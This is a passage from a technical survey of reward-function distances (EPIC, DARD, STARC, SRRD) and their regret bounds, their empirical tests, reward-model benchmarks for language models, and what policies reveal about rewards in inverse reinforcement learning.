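where J is the return under R, and ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of R over the coverage distribution. K expresses the coverage condition: at every time step, neither optimal policy may make any transition with more than K times the probability that the coverage distribution gives it. If an optimal policy uses a transition with no coverage, no K is large enough, and the theorem is silent. Uniform coverage always works, with K at most |S|²|A|. Coverage that leaves out implausible transitions allows a smaller K and a tighter bound, but it takes some knowledge of where the optimal policies go.

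The number 16 comes from the proof. At each step, a policy's expected rewards under the two standardised reward functions differ by at most K times the average gap between those functions over the coverage distribution. Summing over the discounted steps divides this bound by 1 − γ. Such a difference enters the regret twice, once when comparing the best achievable returns and once when evaluating π′. The average gap is at most 2D, and converting back to the original reward's scale multiplies the bound by at most 4‖R‖. Multiplying the numerical factors gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16.

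Such a bound can be very loose. With uniform coverage of the example's eight combinations of state, action and next state, K is 8, ‖R1‖ is about 0.71 and the bound for R1 and R3 is about 95. The true regret is 2/3, and no policy could lose more than 2, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below about 0.011. The theorem does establish that regret must go to zero as the EPIC distance does, for any dynamics, as long as the coverage condition holds. Gleave and colleagues prove a version for continuous environments that also requires the rewards to vary smoothly.

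The proof treats D as half the straight-line distance between the canonical rewards after each has been divided by its size. Skalse and colleagues point out in their paper on STARC that this is true only if the coverage distribution matches the distributions in the canonicalisation formula, with the two states drawn independently. EPIC's definition doesn't require this match, and transitions sampled from an agent's behaviour generally don't satisfy it, because the state an agent reaches depends on its previous state.

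### DARD: use only steps that can happen

Suppose that a home robot has learned a reward from data. EPIC's formula asks what this reward would be if the robot teleported across the room. Nothing like that was in the training data, so the answer is close to arbitrary, yet it enters the canonical reward of every step. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, make this objection and propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD. It assumes a model of the environment's transitions, which may itself be learned, and changes the formula to

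C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, Z) − R(s, U, Y) − γR(Y, U, Z)]

Y is now a state that the agent could reach from s by a random action, and Z is a state that it could reach from s′. DARD then computes the Pearson distance as before. In the running example, a random action leads to A or B with equal probability from either state, so DARD gives the same distances as EPIC, 0 and 0.53.

The last term is odd because it pairs Y with Z, although Z follows from s′ and not from Y. For example, a robot in a hallway can enter the kitchen or the garden, and the kitchen leads to a pantry. If the step under comparison goes from the hallway to the kitchen, Y may be the garden and Z the pantry, so the formula includes the reward for moving directly from the garden to the pantry. The mismatch is needed because, when R is shaped with Φ, the first term in the brackets contributes γ²Φ(Z), which only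 a last term with the same distribution of Z can cancel. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that these steps are not quite realistic, but regard them as much closer to reality than EPIC's.

Skalse and colleagues raise more objections to DARD. The last term of its transformation depends jointly on s and s′, which is impossible under potential shaping, so the transformed reward may not be equivalent to the original. It is unclear whether the two rank policies in the same order, or whether two rewards with the same transformed version must be equivalent. Applying the transformation a second time can also change the result. DARD has no regret bound, and it is not designed to remove successor redistribution, although such redistribution does not affect how policies are ranked within a fixed environment.

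They also prove that DARD can be positive between rewards that differ only on impossible transitions. However, they draw the two states of the compared step independently, whereas Wulfe and colleagues take these steps from an agent's actual behaviour. Sampling from behaviour rules out this counterexample, but it does not rule out the route from the garden to the pantry.

Wulfe and colleagues report that their method, DARD, is less reliable when time steps are short and the reward is smooth, such as minus the distance to a goal. DARD compares each step with others that were possible nearby. In these cases, all of the steps have almost the same reward, so what is left after the subtraction is largely noise in the learned reward.

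### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

Skalse and colleagues start from a fixed environment and the policy-ordering theorem. Their STARC metrics (for Standardised Reward Comparison) are a family of distances built in three steps:

1. Canonicalise. Apply a linear function c that gives two rewards the same output exactly when they differ by shaping and redistribution, and whose output differs from its input only in these ways.
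2. Normalise. Divide c(R) by its size, by any measure of size that is a norm. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it alone.
3. Measure the distance between the two results, with any metric that stays within constant factors of a norm.

For the first step they offer value-adjusted levelling. Fix any policy, for instance one that acts at random, and let V be its value function under R. Then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, Y) − V(s) + γV(Y)]

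where Y is the next state after taking a in s. The average over Y removes redistribution. V removes shaping, because shaping with Φ lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), and the two changes cancel. The formula requires no explicit transition probabilities. An analyst who can run the environment can sample Y and estimate V by standard reinforcement learning, with the policy held fixed.

In the example, with the coin-tossing policy, V is 1 in both states under R1, while under R3, V(A) = 3/4 and V(B) = 1/4. The levelled rewards are the same lists that EPIC produced, because tossing a coin makes the next state independent of the present one. With ordinary straight-line length in the second and third steps, the STARC distance between R1 and R3 is about 1.05 on a scale from 0 to 2, exactly twice the EPIC distance. In most environments, the two distances would not have this exact relationship.

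Policies can be pictured as points of a polytope and rewards as directions. Shaping and redistribution move a reward at right angles to the polytope, which affects all policies equally. Canonicalisation removes these dimensions, and normalisation then puts every remaining direction on the surface of a ball. The distance between two rewards is then essentially the angle between their projections onto the space in which the polytope lies. A perpendicular projection turns R1 into (−0.6, 0.2, −0.2, 0.6) and R3 into (−0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1), which are 66° apart. Value-adjusted levelling projects at a slant and gives 63°. Both methods give STARC metrics.

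### Soundness, completeness and uniqueness

A distance d is sound if it limits regret from above in the following sense. There is a constant U such that, for any rewards R and R′ and any policies π and π′, if R′ ranks π′ at least as high as π, then

J(π) − J(π′) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d(R, R′)

Here J is again the return under R, with its maximum and minimum taken over all policies. This definition requires more than the bound in EPIC's original theorem. It covers every pair of policies, so it also applies to an agent whose training stops early. It also measures the loss relative to the range of returns the agent could achieve.

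Comparing all pairs of policies can reveal larger losses. Under R3, moving to B and staying there earns 1, and so does a policy whose occupancy measure is three quarters that of alternating and one quarter that of staying in A. An agent trained on R3 could drift from the first policy to the second without losing any return under R3, while its return under R1 fell from 2 to 1. That loss is half the range, compared with a third when the agent optimises R3 fully.

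Completeness is the reverse requirement. There must be a constant L > 0 such that, for any R and R′, some pair of policies satisfies the same condition and has

J(π) − J(π′) ≥ L × (max J − min J) × d(R, R′)

The distance d must also be zero between any two rewards that each give every policy the same return. If a distance is sound, rewards that are close under it can safely be exchanged. Completeness means that using one reward as a proxy for a distant one is unsafe, because there are two policies where the one with at least as high a return under the proxy has a substantially lower return under the other reward.

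Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is sound and complete for finite environments in which the agent can reach every state. Completeness follows from the geometry. The polytope has an interior, so it contains a small ball. A slice through the ball's centre, along the plane of the two projected rewards, is a disc with a diameter along which the proxy's return is constant. The policies at the two ends of this diameter are tied under the proxy. Their returns under the true reward differ by the diameter times the length of the projected true reward times the sine of the angle between the two projected rewards, and this difference grows with the STARC distance.

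Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. If d₁ and d₂ are two such distances, then L₁d₁ is at most the worst normalised regret, which is at most U₂d₂. So d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have given an essentially complete answer to how to measure the distance between rewards, and that nobody should expect to improve on it substantially.

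That seems too strong, because constant factors can decide which of two candidates is closer. Let R3 be the true reward, and compare R1 with R4 = (0, 1, 0, −2), which gives 1 for moving from A to B and −2 for staying in B. R1 is closer to R3 under value-adjusted levelling, at 63° against 66° for R4. R4 is closer under perpendicular projection, at 61° against 66° for R1. The ranking by regret also depends on how regret is measured. R4 has the same optimal policy as R3, so fully optimising R4 loses nothing, while fully optimising R1 loses a quarter of the range. Over all pairs of policies, though, R4 can lose six sevenths of the range and R1 only half. The theorem guarantees that a STARC distance near zero means low regret in all of these senses, but it doesn't determine the ranking of two proxies that are both some way off. Skalse and colleagues leave open which STARC metric works best in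 practice.

### Should the distance depend on the environment?

Computing STARC requires the environment's transition dynamics, which EPIC ignores. The table shows how this difference affects five comparisons. All distributions are uniform. The STARC metric uses value-adjusted levelling with a coin-tossing policy, and its values are halved so that both distances run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the largest normalised regret over all pairs of policies, treating the first reward as the true one.

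| Rewards compared | Environment | EPIC | STARC | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R1 and R3 | Original | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1/2 |
| R1 and R3 | Agent can't leave B | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| R1 and −R1, each with 100 added for an impossible step | Original | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Two ways of paying for one action | Any | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row is a small version of a proof by Skalse and colleagues that EPIC is unsound in every environment. R1 and its negative rank all policies in opposite orders. The example adds 100 to both rewards whenever the agent chooses to stay in A but ends up in B. This never happens in the original environment, so the rankings remain opposite. But the shared 100 largely determines the correlation, so the EPIC distance between the two rewards is only 0.02.

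This is consistent with EPIC's regret bound, because the bound is relative to the size of the reward, and the 100 makes the reward very large. For the fourth row, the original theorem only limits regret to about 156, which is no help in an environment where the most anyone can lose is 2. Skalse and colleagues confirm the bound and extend it from optimal policies to all pairs of policies, with a constant that works for every set of dynamics. However, they argue that regret should be measured against the achievable range, because an agent that loses nearly everything it could have gained has suffered a serious loss, however large the reward might be on steps that never occur.

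Gleave and colleagues, however, include impossible steps deliberately, since a step that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment. If the agent in the fourth row began to slip from A into B, both rewards would give about 100 for that step and lead to largely the same behavior, so 0.02 would be a reasonable figure in that environment. In another of their examples, a small grid with a cliff, two rewards have the same optimal policies as long as every move succeeds. When the agent may slip, however, one of the rewards makes it worth accepting a penalty to walk further from the edge. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, and a test confined to the grid without slipping would have missed the difference.

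The third row shows the same danger for STARC. A distance of 0 is correct when the agent can't leave B. But suppose that this environment is a simulator, and that the real one has a way out of B. A developer who relied on the simulator would not learn that optimising R3 loses a third of the range in the real environment. Skalse and colleagues reply that one can compute the distance with the transitions of whatever environment the agent will work in, and they don't regard the dependence as a meaningful limitation. Their reply works if the developer can sample from that environment, but not if nobody yet knows what it will be like.

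The second and third rows also show why no distance that ignores the environment can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. R1 and R3 conflict in the original environment, so a sound distance between them must be positive. When the agent can't leave B, no pair of policies produces any regret, so a complete distance must be zero. A distance that ignores the environment is the same in both cases, so it can't be both sound and complete. Gleave and colleagues make the same point with an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does, so all policies get the same expected reward and regret is always zero. Their example works only for rewards that don't depend on the action, since otherwise an agent could get more by choosing the action with the higher reward. The trap in B doesn't need this restriction.

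Appealing to other environments doesn't resolve the problem in the last row, however. Skalse and colleagues constructed a pair of rewards that are nonzero for only one action in one state. In the running example, suppose one reward is 1 if the agent chooses to stay in A and succeeds, and 0.1 if it chooses to stay but slips into B. The other reward is 0.1 for success and 1 for slipping. Whatever the chance of slipping, both rewards are positive on average for that choice and zero for any other, so both rank policies by how often, with discounting, they choose to stay in A. The two rewards rank all policies identically in every environment with these states and actions, but their EPIC distance is still 0.74. A large EPIC distance therefore doesn't prove that two rewards conflict in any environment.

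STARC is a strong choice when the environment is known or the developer can sample it. A STARC distance of zero means that two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and the distance bounds the loss from optimizing the wrong reward, relative to the difference in value between the best and worst policies. If the agent may end up in any of several environments, one can compute a STARC distance in each and take the largest. EPIC fits better when nobody can list the environments in advance, as long as its user checks how large the rewards are on transitions that may never happen.

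## Do reward distances predict how a trained agent behaves?

The regret theorems cover the worst case, and their bounds are often too loose to be informative about an ordinary pair of rewards. To find out whether a distance is useful in practice, researchers measure how far a learned reward is from the true one, train an agent on the learned reward, and check whether agents perform worse when the distance is larger.

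### Four learned rewards in a maze

Gleave and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2020 to test EPIC. They learned four rewards from synthetic data in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point must travel round a wall to a goal. They fitted one reward directly to labelled values and another to comparisons between trajectories. They learned the other two with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward to distinguish an expert's behaviour from an imitator's while the imitator learns from that reward. One AIRL reward depended only on states, and the other depended on both states and actions.

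Gleave and colleagues computed each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward with three coverage distributions, taken from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. Then they trained new agents on each reward, with nine random seeds, in the original maze and in one where the wall had moved. The table gives the agents' average return under the true reward. The last row is for Mirage, a reward designed to defeat EPIC.

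| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
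| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The two learned rewards within 0.1 of the true reward produced agents about as good as the true reward did, and the two more than 0.4 away produced very poor ones. This was also true in the changed maze, although the distances came from data collected in the original maze. The experiment doesn't show that EPIC can rank two good rewards, because the reward fitted to comparisons was further from the true reward than the one fitted to values, yet produced better agents in the changed maze than either of them.

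Two simpler distances served as baselines, one based on the correlation between episode returns and the other on the nearest points of equivalence classes. Both also placed the AIRL rewards further from the true reward, but how much further depended heavily on coverage. Under random coverage, the nearest-point distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for the states-only AIRL reward as for the reward fitted to comparisons. Under expert coverage, it was only twice as large. With EPIC, the ratio stayed between 5 and 8. In another task, where a point accelerates along a line, the baseline distances between two equivalent rewards were 0.58 and 0.56, while the EPIC distance was less than 0.001.

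Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one state on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. A random policy rarely gets there and the expert almost never does, so with coverage from either policy, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than any learned reward did. Agents trained on it performed about as badly as the worst agents in the table. The mixed policy exposed the problem because its expert part often took it around the wall and its random part then made it wander. Someone evaluating a real learned reward wouldn't know which states the coverage had to include.

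The AIRL rewards failed in a less artificial way. The imitators that learned alongside them did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the imitators made, but not on those an untrained agent makes. McKinney, Duan and colleagues call this a relearning failure in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, and demonstrate it in small tabular environments and continuous control. An agent's good performance is therefore weak evidence that the reward it learned from is good.

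### Why a small error can still cause a large loss

People usually judge a learned reward by its average error on held-out data. Skalse and colleagues object that this measures error only on the distribution the data came from, and that optimising the reward changes the distribution.

In the two-state example, a learned reward with a small average error can produce an agent that earns no true reward. Suppose R1 is the true reward and the training data come from agents that nearly always move to B and stay there, so that the transition AA makes up one in a thousand recorded steps. A learned reward of (1.2, 1, 0, 1) is correct except on AA, and its average error on the data is 0.0012. An agent that optimises it will stay in A forever, because that earns 2.4 under the learned reward, while moving to B and staying there earns 2. Under R1, staying in A earns 0 out of a possible 2.

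The reasoning behind EPIC's regret bound also shows what would rule this out. Let ε be the average absolute error on the data, and let K be the largest ratio, over all transitions, between how often the truly best policy or the trained agent makes the transition and how often the data include it. Then

regret ≤ 2Kε/(1 − γ)

In the example, an agent that stays in A makes only a transition that accounts for one in a thousand of those in the data, so K is 1000 and the bound is 4.8. When the data include every transition, a small enough error guarantees low regret, but how small it must be depends on the rarest transition the trained agent might rely on. Training pushes the agent towards transitions whose learned reward is too high, even if they are rare in the data.

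Mirage doesn't contradict EPIC's bound, because the ratio for an agent heading to the mirage is enormous. In RLHF, the penalty for drifting from the starting model helps keep the ratio down by discouraging responses the starting model would almost never give.

### STARC in random environments

The maze study compared only a handful of rewards. In 2023, Skalse and colleagues tested distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards, in randomly generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount rate of 0.95. For each pair they calculated the regret from optimising one reward instead of the other. The correlation between regret and distance was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC metric that used value-adjusted levelling and the same straight-line norm as the other two. A linear relationship with distance therefore accounts for about 61% of the variation in regret (the squared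 correlation) for EPIC and DARD, and 73% for STARC.

The experiments covered more than 200 combinations of canonicalisation, normalisation and final metric. Value-adjusted levelling beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 matched comparisons, but the choice of norm could matter far more. Replacing the straight-line norm with the sum of absolute differences raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one pair of norms based on the largest single difference cut the correlation for EPIC's canonicalisation to 0.052. Some metrics that removed potential shaping but not successor redistribution did as well as STARC, provided their norm weighted each transition by its probability. Such a norm ignores impossible transitions, so much of STARC's advantage may come from ignoring them too.

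The test favoured STARC in one respect, because it measured regret in the same environment whose transitions the STARC metric had used. The experiment therefore does not show how well either STARC or EPIC predicts regret after the environment changes.

Small environments also allow exact calculation. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm with an 11-dimensional continuous state, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distances from samples, on a scale from 0 to 2. Their estimates of the distance from the true reward were

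- 0.90 for the true reward with random potential shaping
- 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target
- 1.38 for a random reward
- 1.71 for the negative of the true reward.

The estimates are in the right order, but the shaped reward's distance should be 0 because it is equivalent to the original. Skalse and colleagues attribute the excess to noise, which always counts as positive in a sum of absolute values. That can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate for the original's negative is below 2, the true distance between exactly opposite rewards. Independent noise in the two canonical rewards would explain both errors, since it makes any pair look less related, which pulls the estimate towards √2 ≈ 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. Either way, an estimate like this can rank candidates but is too inaccurate to use in a regret bound.

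### When most transitions are missing from the data

Noise is worse when the data contain few of the transitions that the formula needs. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that EPIC no longer cancels potential shaping when many transitions are missing. The usual way to estimate its averages is to add up the rewards of the sampled transitions and divide by the number of transitions the formula needs, so the averages come out too small.

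They demonstrated this with eight states and a reward that was 1 everywhere, plus random shaping. A given step should then have the same canonical reward whatever the shaping. Over 1,000 random potentials, the standard deviation of that canonical reward was 0 with every transition available, 2.84 with a third of them missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing.

Their alternative is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD). To canonicalise the step from s to s′, it averages over the states that actually follow s and s′ in the environment, as DARD does, but takes the centring term from the whole sample, as EPIC does. This leaves some of the potential on four groups of states, which SRRD cancels by adding four more average rewards, for steps out of those groups. The added steps end in only two groups of states, each used twice with opposite signs, so the potentials they introduce there cancel.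 Some of the averages still involve steps the agent may never make, but the sample will usually contain at least a few of them. If such steps are the only ones missing, the largest error that leftover shaping can cause, relative to the possible size of the canonical reward, is a third as large for SRRD as for EPIC, and half as large as for DARD.

Nyanhongo and colleagues first compared samples of a reward with samples of a shaped version of it in two 20-by-20 grid worlds, so the correct distance was always zero. SRRD approached zero with much less data than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, coverage stayed below 10% however much data they collected, and EPIC did hardly better than correlation without canonicalisation.

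A distance that was zero for every pair would have scored perfectly on that test, so their second experiment also required telling rewards apart. They took reward functions for several agents, some written by hand and others inferred from behaviour, and identified each reward's agent from the labelled rewards closest to it. They tested four types of reward in each of seven domains, including the game StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. With hand-written rewards in StarCraft II, it identified 76.5% of agents correctly, against 67.4% for EPIC and 69.5% for DARD. In most cases the margin was a few percentage points. Nyanhongo and colleagues left out STARC because it requires a value function, which takes a lot of computation in large environments. They also didn't train agents on the rewards, so their results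 don't show whether these distances predict regret.

### Scoring reward models for language models

Nobody has the true reward from which to measure the distance to a language model's reward model. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that distances suit cases where a dataset contains ground-truth rewards. Developers instead have pairs of responses labelled with which is better, so the standard score is accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives the better response the higher number.

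*RewardBench* (2024) set the pattern by pairing each prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on subtle errors and differences of style, and found that even the best did hardly better than chance when style favored the wrong answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 1,865 prompts, most of them new. On most prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first *RewardBench*.

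Accuracy is a weaker test of a reward than any of the distances. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with true rewards of 0, 1 and 10, and a reward model scores them 0, 9 and 10. Its accuracy is 100% because it ranks them in the right order. But if one language model always gives the middle response and another picks at random between the worst and the best, the second has the higher average true reward (5 against 1), while the first has the higher average score from the reward model (9 against 5). If all three responses have equal weight, the two rewards are 0.42 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Perfect accuracy only requires two rewards to rank single responses in the same order, while having the same policy ordering also requires them to rank every mix of responses in the same order.

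What matters in a reward model depends on how it is used. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one, so only its ranking of the responses matters. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 responses per prompt, on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between the models' benchmark scores and their average performance on these tasks was 0.87.

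The results were different when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 over nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores led to weaker results, but those scoring anywhere between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark all did about equally well, matching a comparison model that had learned directly from the preference data and averaged 60.3. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the language model. These had been built from a different starting model than the one being trained. They found the same pattern with other benchmarks, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of downloading the model.

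A developer's goals may also differ from the benchmark's. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that what counts as a good refusal depends on an organisation's policies, and doubts that general benchmarks can compare reward models built for different policies. General ability also doesn't guarantee skill at a particular task. On a hard set of English-to-Chinese translations, a small evaluation model from 2022 picked the better translation 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o.

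### What makes a reward model a good teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why accuracy can fail to predict the result of training. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely when its reward is above the average for that prompt, and less likely when it is below. If all the responses that the language model is likely to give have almost the same reward, it has almost nothing to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. Reward variance measures the spread of rewards over the language model's own responses. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as this variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the lower bound is ten times larger.

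In the main experiment, a high-quality reward model served as the true reward. The researchers trained five reward models on its labels, varying how many of the training responses came from the language model they would later train, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they trained the language model on each.

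The sixth reward model had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with models that had variances between 0.314 and 0.630 and accuracies between 59% and 66% on the language model's own responses. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on those responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, and Razin and colleagues say that accuracy and gain are not always negatively related. High variance is also not enough if accuracy is low. One publicly available reward model had the highest variance for every language model they tried, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward rose less than that variance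 would suggest.

The true reward had a variance of only 0.256, and in the first couple of passes, training on some of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on it directly. With longer training they lost this advantage, and the true reward could start to fall. So a reward at distance zero from the true reward may not be the best one for a short training run. Distances such as STARC bound how much an agent can lose by following the wrong reward, but they don't measure how quickly it learns.

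Variance also depends on the language model, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's likely responses and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues found that which of four public reward models worked best depended on the language model being trained. This might explain part of what Malik and colleagues saw with mismatched starting models, though neither team tested that.

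### Agreement with people's opinions

Accuracy can only be measured on questions that have a correct answer, and many don't. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven reward models with the opinions of demographic groups, using survey questions from the Pew Research Center and a collection of people's conversations with language models. Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. She then measured how far these probabilities were from the share of each group that chose each answer.

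The overall level of agreement depended mostly on the reward model. On the conversations, agreement with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. The ranking of groups by agreement was more stable across models. On the survey questions, the average rank correlation between reward models was 0.67, and all seven models tended to agree best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. The ranking was most consistent for income groups (0.91) and hardly consistent for US citizenship (0.05).

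The level of agreement is hard to interpret because a softmax depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change how policies are ordered, but it puts nearly all the probability on one answer. A reward model with nearly equal scores gives every answer a similar probability, so it may look close to any group whose members disagree. Elle relies more on the ranking of groups, arguing that reward models with the same preference rankings will produce the same language model. The squeezed reward in the experiment by Razin and colleagues is a counterexample, at least for training runs of ordinary length.

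### Canonicalised distances for language models

The tests of EPIC, STARC and SRRD described above used control tasks, games, robot manipulation and medical records. Nyanhongo and colleagues mention reward functions for language models as future work.

The mathematics would carry over easily when each prompt gets a single response. Value-adjusted levelling would remove potential shaping by subtracting, for each prompt, the average reward of the starting model's responses. One could then divide each reward model's rewards by their overall spread and compare two models on the same set of responses, without training anything. Unlike accuracy, this comparison would distinguish scores of 0, 1 and 10 from scores of 0, 9 and 10.

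Such a distance would have two known weaknesses. First, if the spread is measured over the starting model's responses, dividing by it removes the reward variance that Razin and colleagues found to predict the speed of learning. Second, if all the responses come from the starting model, a reward model that overvalues some response the starting model almost never gives will look as harmless as Mirage did in the maze.

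## What do policies and value functions reveal about the reward behind them?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Researchers use it to study the preferences of people and animals, and to obtain rewards for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to describe. The basic problem is that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so that reward fits any behaviour if the only assumption is that the agent follows an optimal policy.

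To rule out a reward of zero, an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method needs a more specific behavioural model, that is, an assumption about how the policy follows from the reward. The method may assume, for example, that the agent picks at random among all of its best actions, or that it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Under either model, an agent with a reward of zero would try every action, so an agent that strongly favours one action must have some other reward. How much more an observer can learn depends on the model and what the observer sees.

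### From Q-values down to optimal actions

An observer who somehow had the agent's optimal Q-function would learn the most. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

E[R(s, a, s′)] = Q\*(s, a) − γE[max Q\*(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Everything on the right follows from Q\* and the environment, so Q\* fixes the average reward for each state and action. It leaves open only how that average divides among the possible next states, which is successor redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same is true of the Q-function of any given policy. In the two-state example, Q\* under R1 is 1 for moving to A and 2 for moving to B, from either state. Subtracting 0.5 × 2 gives 0 and 1, which is R1 again.

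Usually the observer sees only actions. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, an agent with reward R1 picks B with probability e²/(e¹ + e²), or about 0.73. Under R2, the Q-values for moving to A and to B are 1 and 2 in state A, and −1 and 0 in state B. The gap is still 1 in both states, so the agent again picks B with probability 0.73. Only gaps within a state affect the choice, so the policy shows how much better one action is than another, but not how good the state is. An observer who knows β can therefore determine the reward up to successor redistribution and potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove the same for an entropy-maximising agent, which maximises its return plus a bonus for randomness in its choices. If β is unknown, the observer can't determine the scale of the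 reward either.

An optimal agent reveals less about its reward than a noisy one. Under the reward (0.8, 1, 0, 1), staying in A is almost as good as leaving, and a Boltzmann-rational agent in A picks B with probability only 0.55. The frequency of its mistakes shows how much worse the alternative is. An optimal agent always picks B, as it would under R1, so the observer can't tell the two rewards apart from that choice. An optimal policy determines the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations, and even this requires the agent to mix among all its optimal actions, so that the observer can see which ones are tied.

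Recordings of an optimal agent can reveal even less, because the agent may never visit some states. Suppose an agent with reward R1 starts in B and stays there. The recordings fit R1, but they also fit (1.9, 1, 0, 1), under which an agent placed in A would stay in A. Staying in A forever would then be worth 3.8, but an agent in B must first make a move that earns no reward, which halves the value to 1.9, less than the 2 it gets by staying in B. The recordings therefore still limit the rewards in unvisited states, which can't be high enough to make the agent leave the states it does visit.

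State values also contain less information than Q-values, because V\* gives the value of the best action without identifying that action. For example, R1 and a reward of 1 for every step both give an optimal value of 2 in both states, even though all actions are equally good under the second reward.

| What the observer has | What it leaves open | Rewards it cannot tell from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Q-function | Successor redistribution | Only those that differ on impossible transitions |
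| Noisy policy, known β | The same, plus potential shaping | R2 |
| Full optimal policy | All optimality-preserving transformations | R2 and (0.8, 1, 0, 1) |
| Optimal state values | Any change that keeps the best value in each state | (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1) |

### All the rewards that fit a noisy policy

For entropy-maximising agents there is a formula for the feasible set, which is the set of all rewards that fit a given policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive it for rewards R(s, a) that depend on the state and the chosen action. Let β = 1. Such an agent chooses an action with probability

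π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

where V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions. This soft value includes the bonus for randomness. Taking logarithms and replacing Q(s, a) with R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] gives

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Every reward that produces the policy must have this form. Conversely, any function v of the state can replace V in the formula, and the resulting reward R will still produce the policy. With this reward, exp(R(s, a) + γE[v(s′)]) equals π(a | s) × exp(v(s)). The action probabilities add up to 1, so summing over actions gives exp(v(s)). This is the condition that defines the soft value function, and only one function satisfies it. So v is the soft value function of the new reward, and that reward's policy is the observed π.

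A noisy policy determines the reward except for one unknown number per state, which is the same freedom that potential shaping gives. The policy's soft state values don't determine the reward on their own either, but they supply these missing numbers, so the policy and values together determine the reward exactly.

Economists had reached much the same result almost twenty years earlier. In their dynamic discrete choice models, a person always takes the best option, but each option's payoff includes a random shock that only the person sees. For a two-period version, *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) proves that the analyst must fix the distribution of the shocks, the discount factor, and both the current payoff and the future value of one reference option to recover a unique set of payoffs for the other options from the observed choices. Different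 assumptions give another set that fits the choices equally well.

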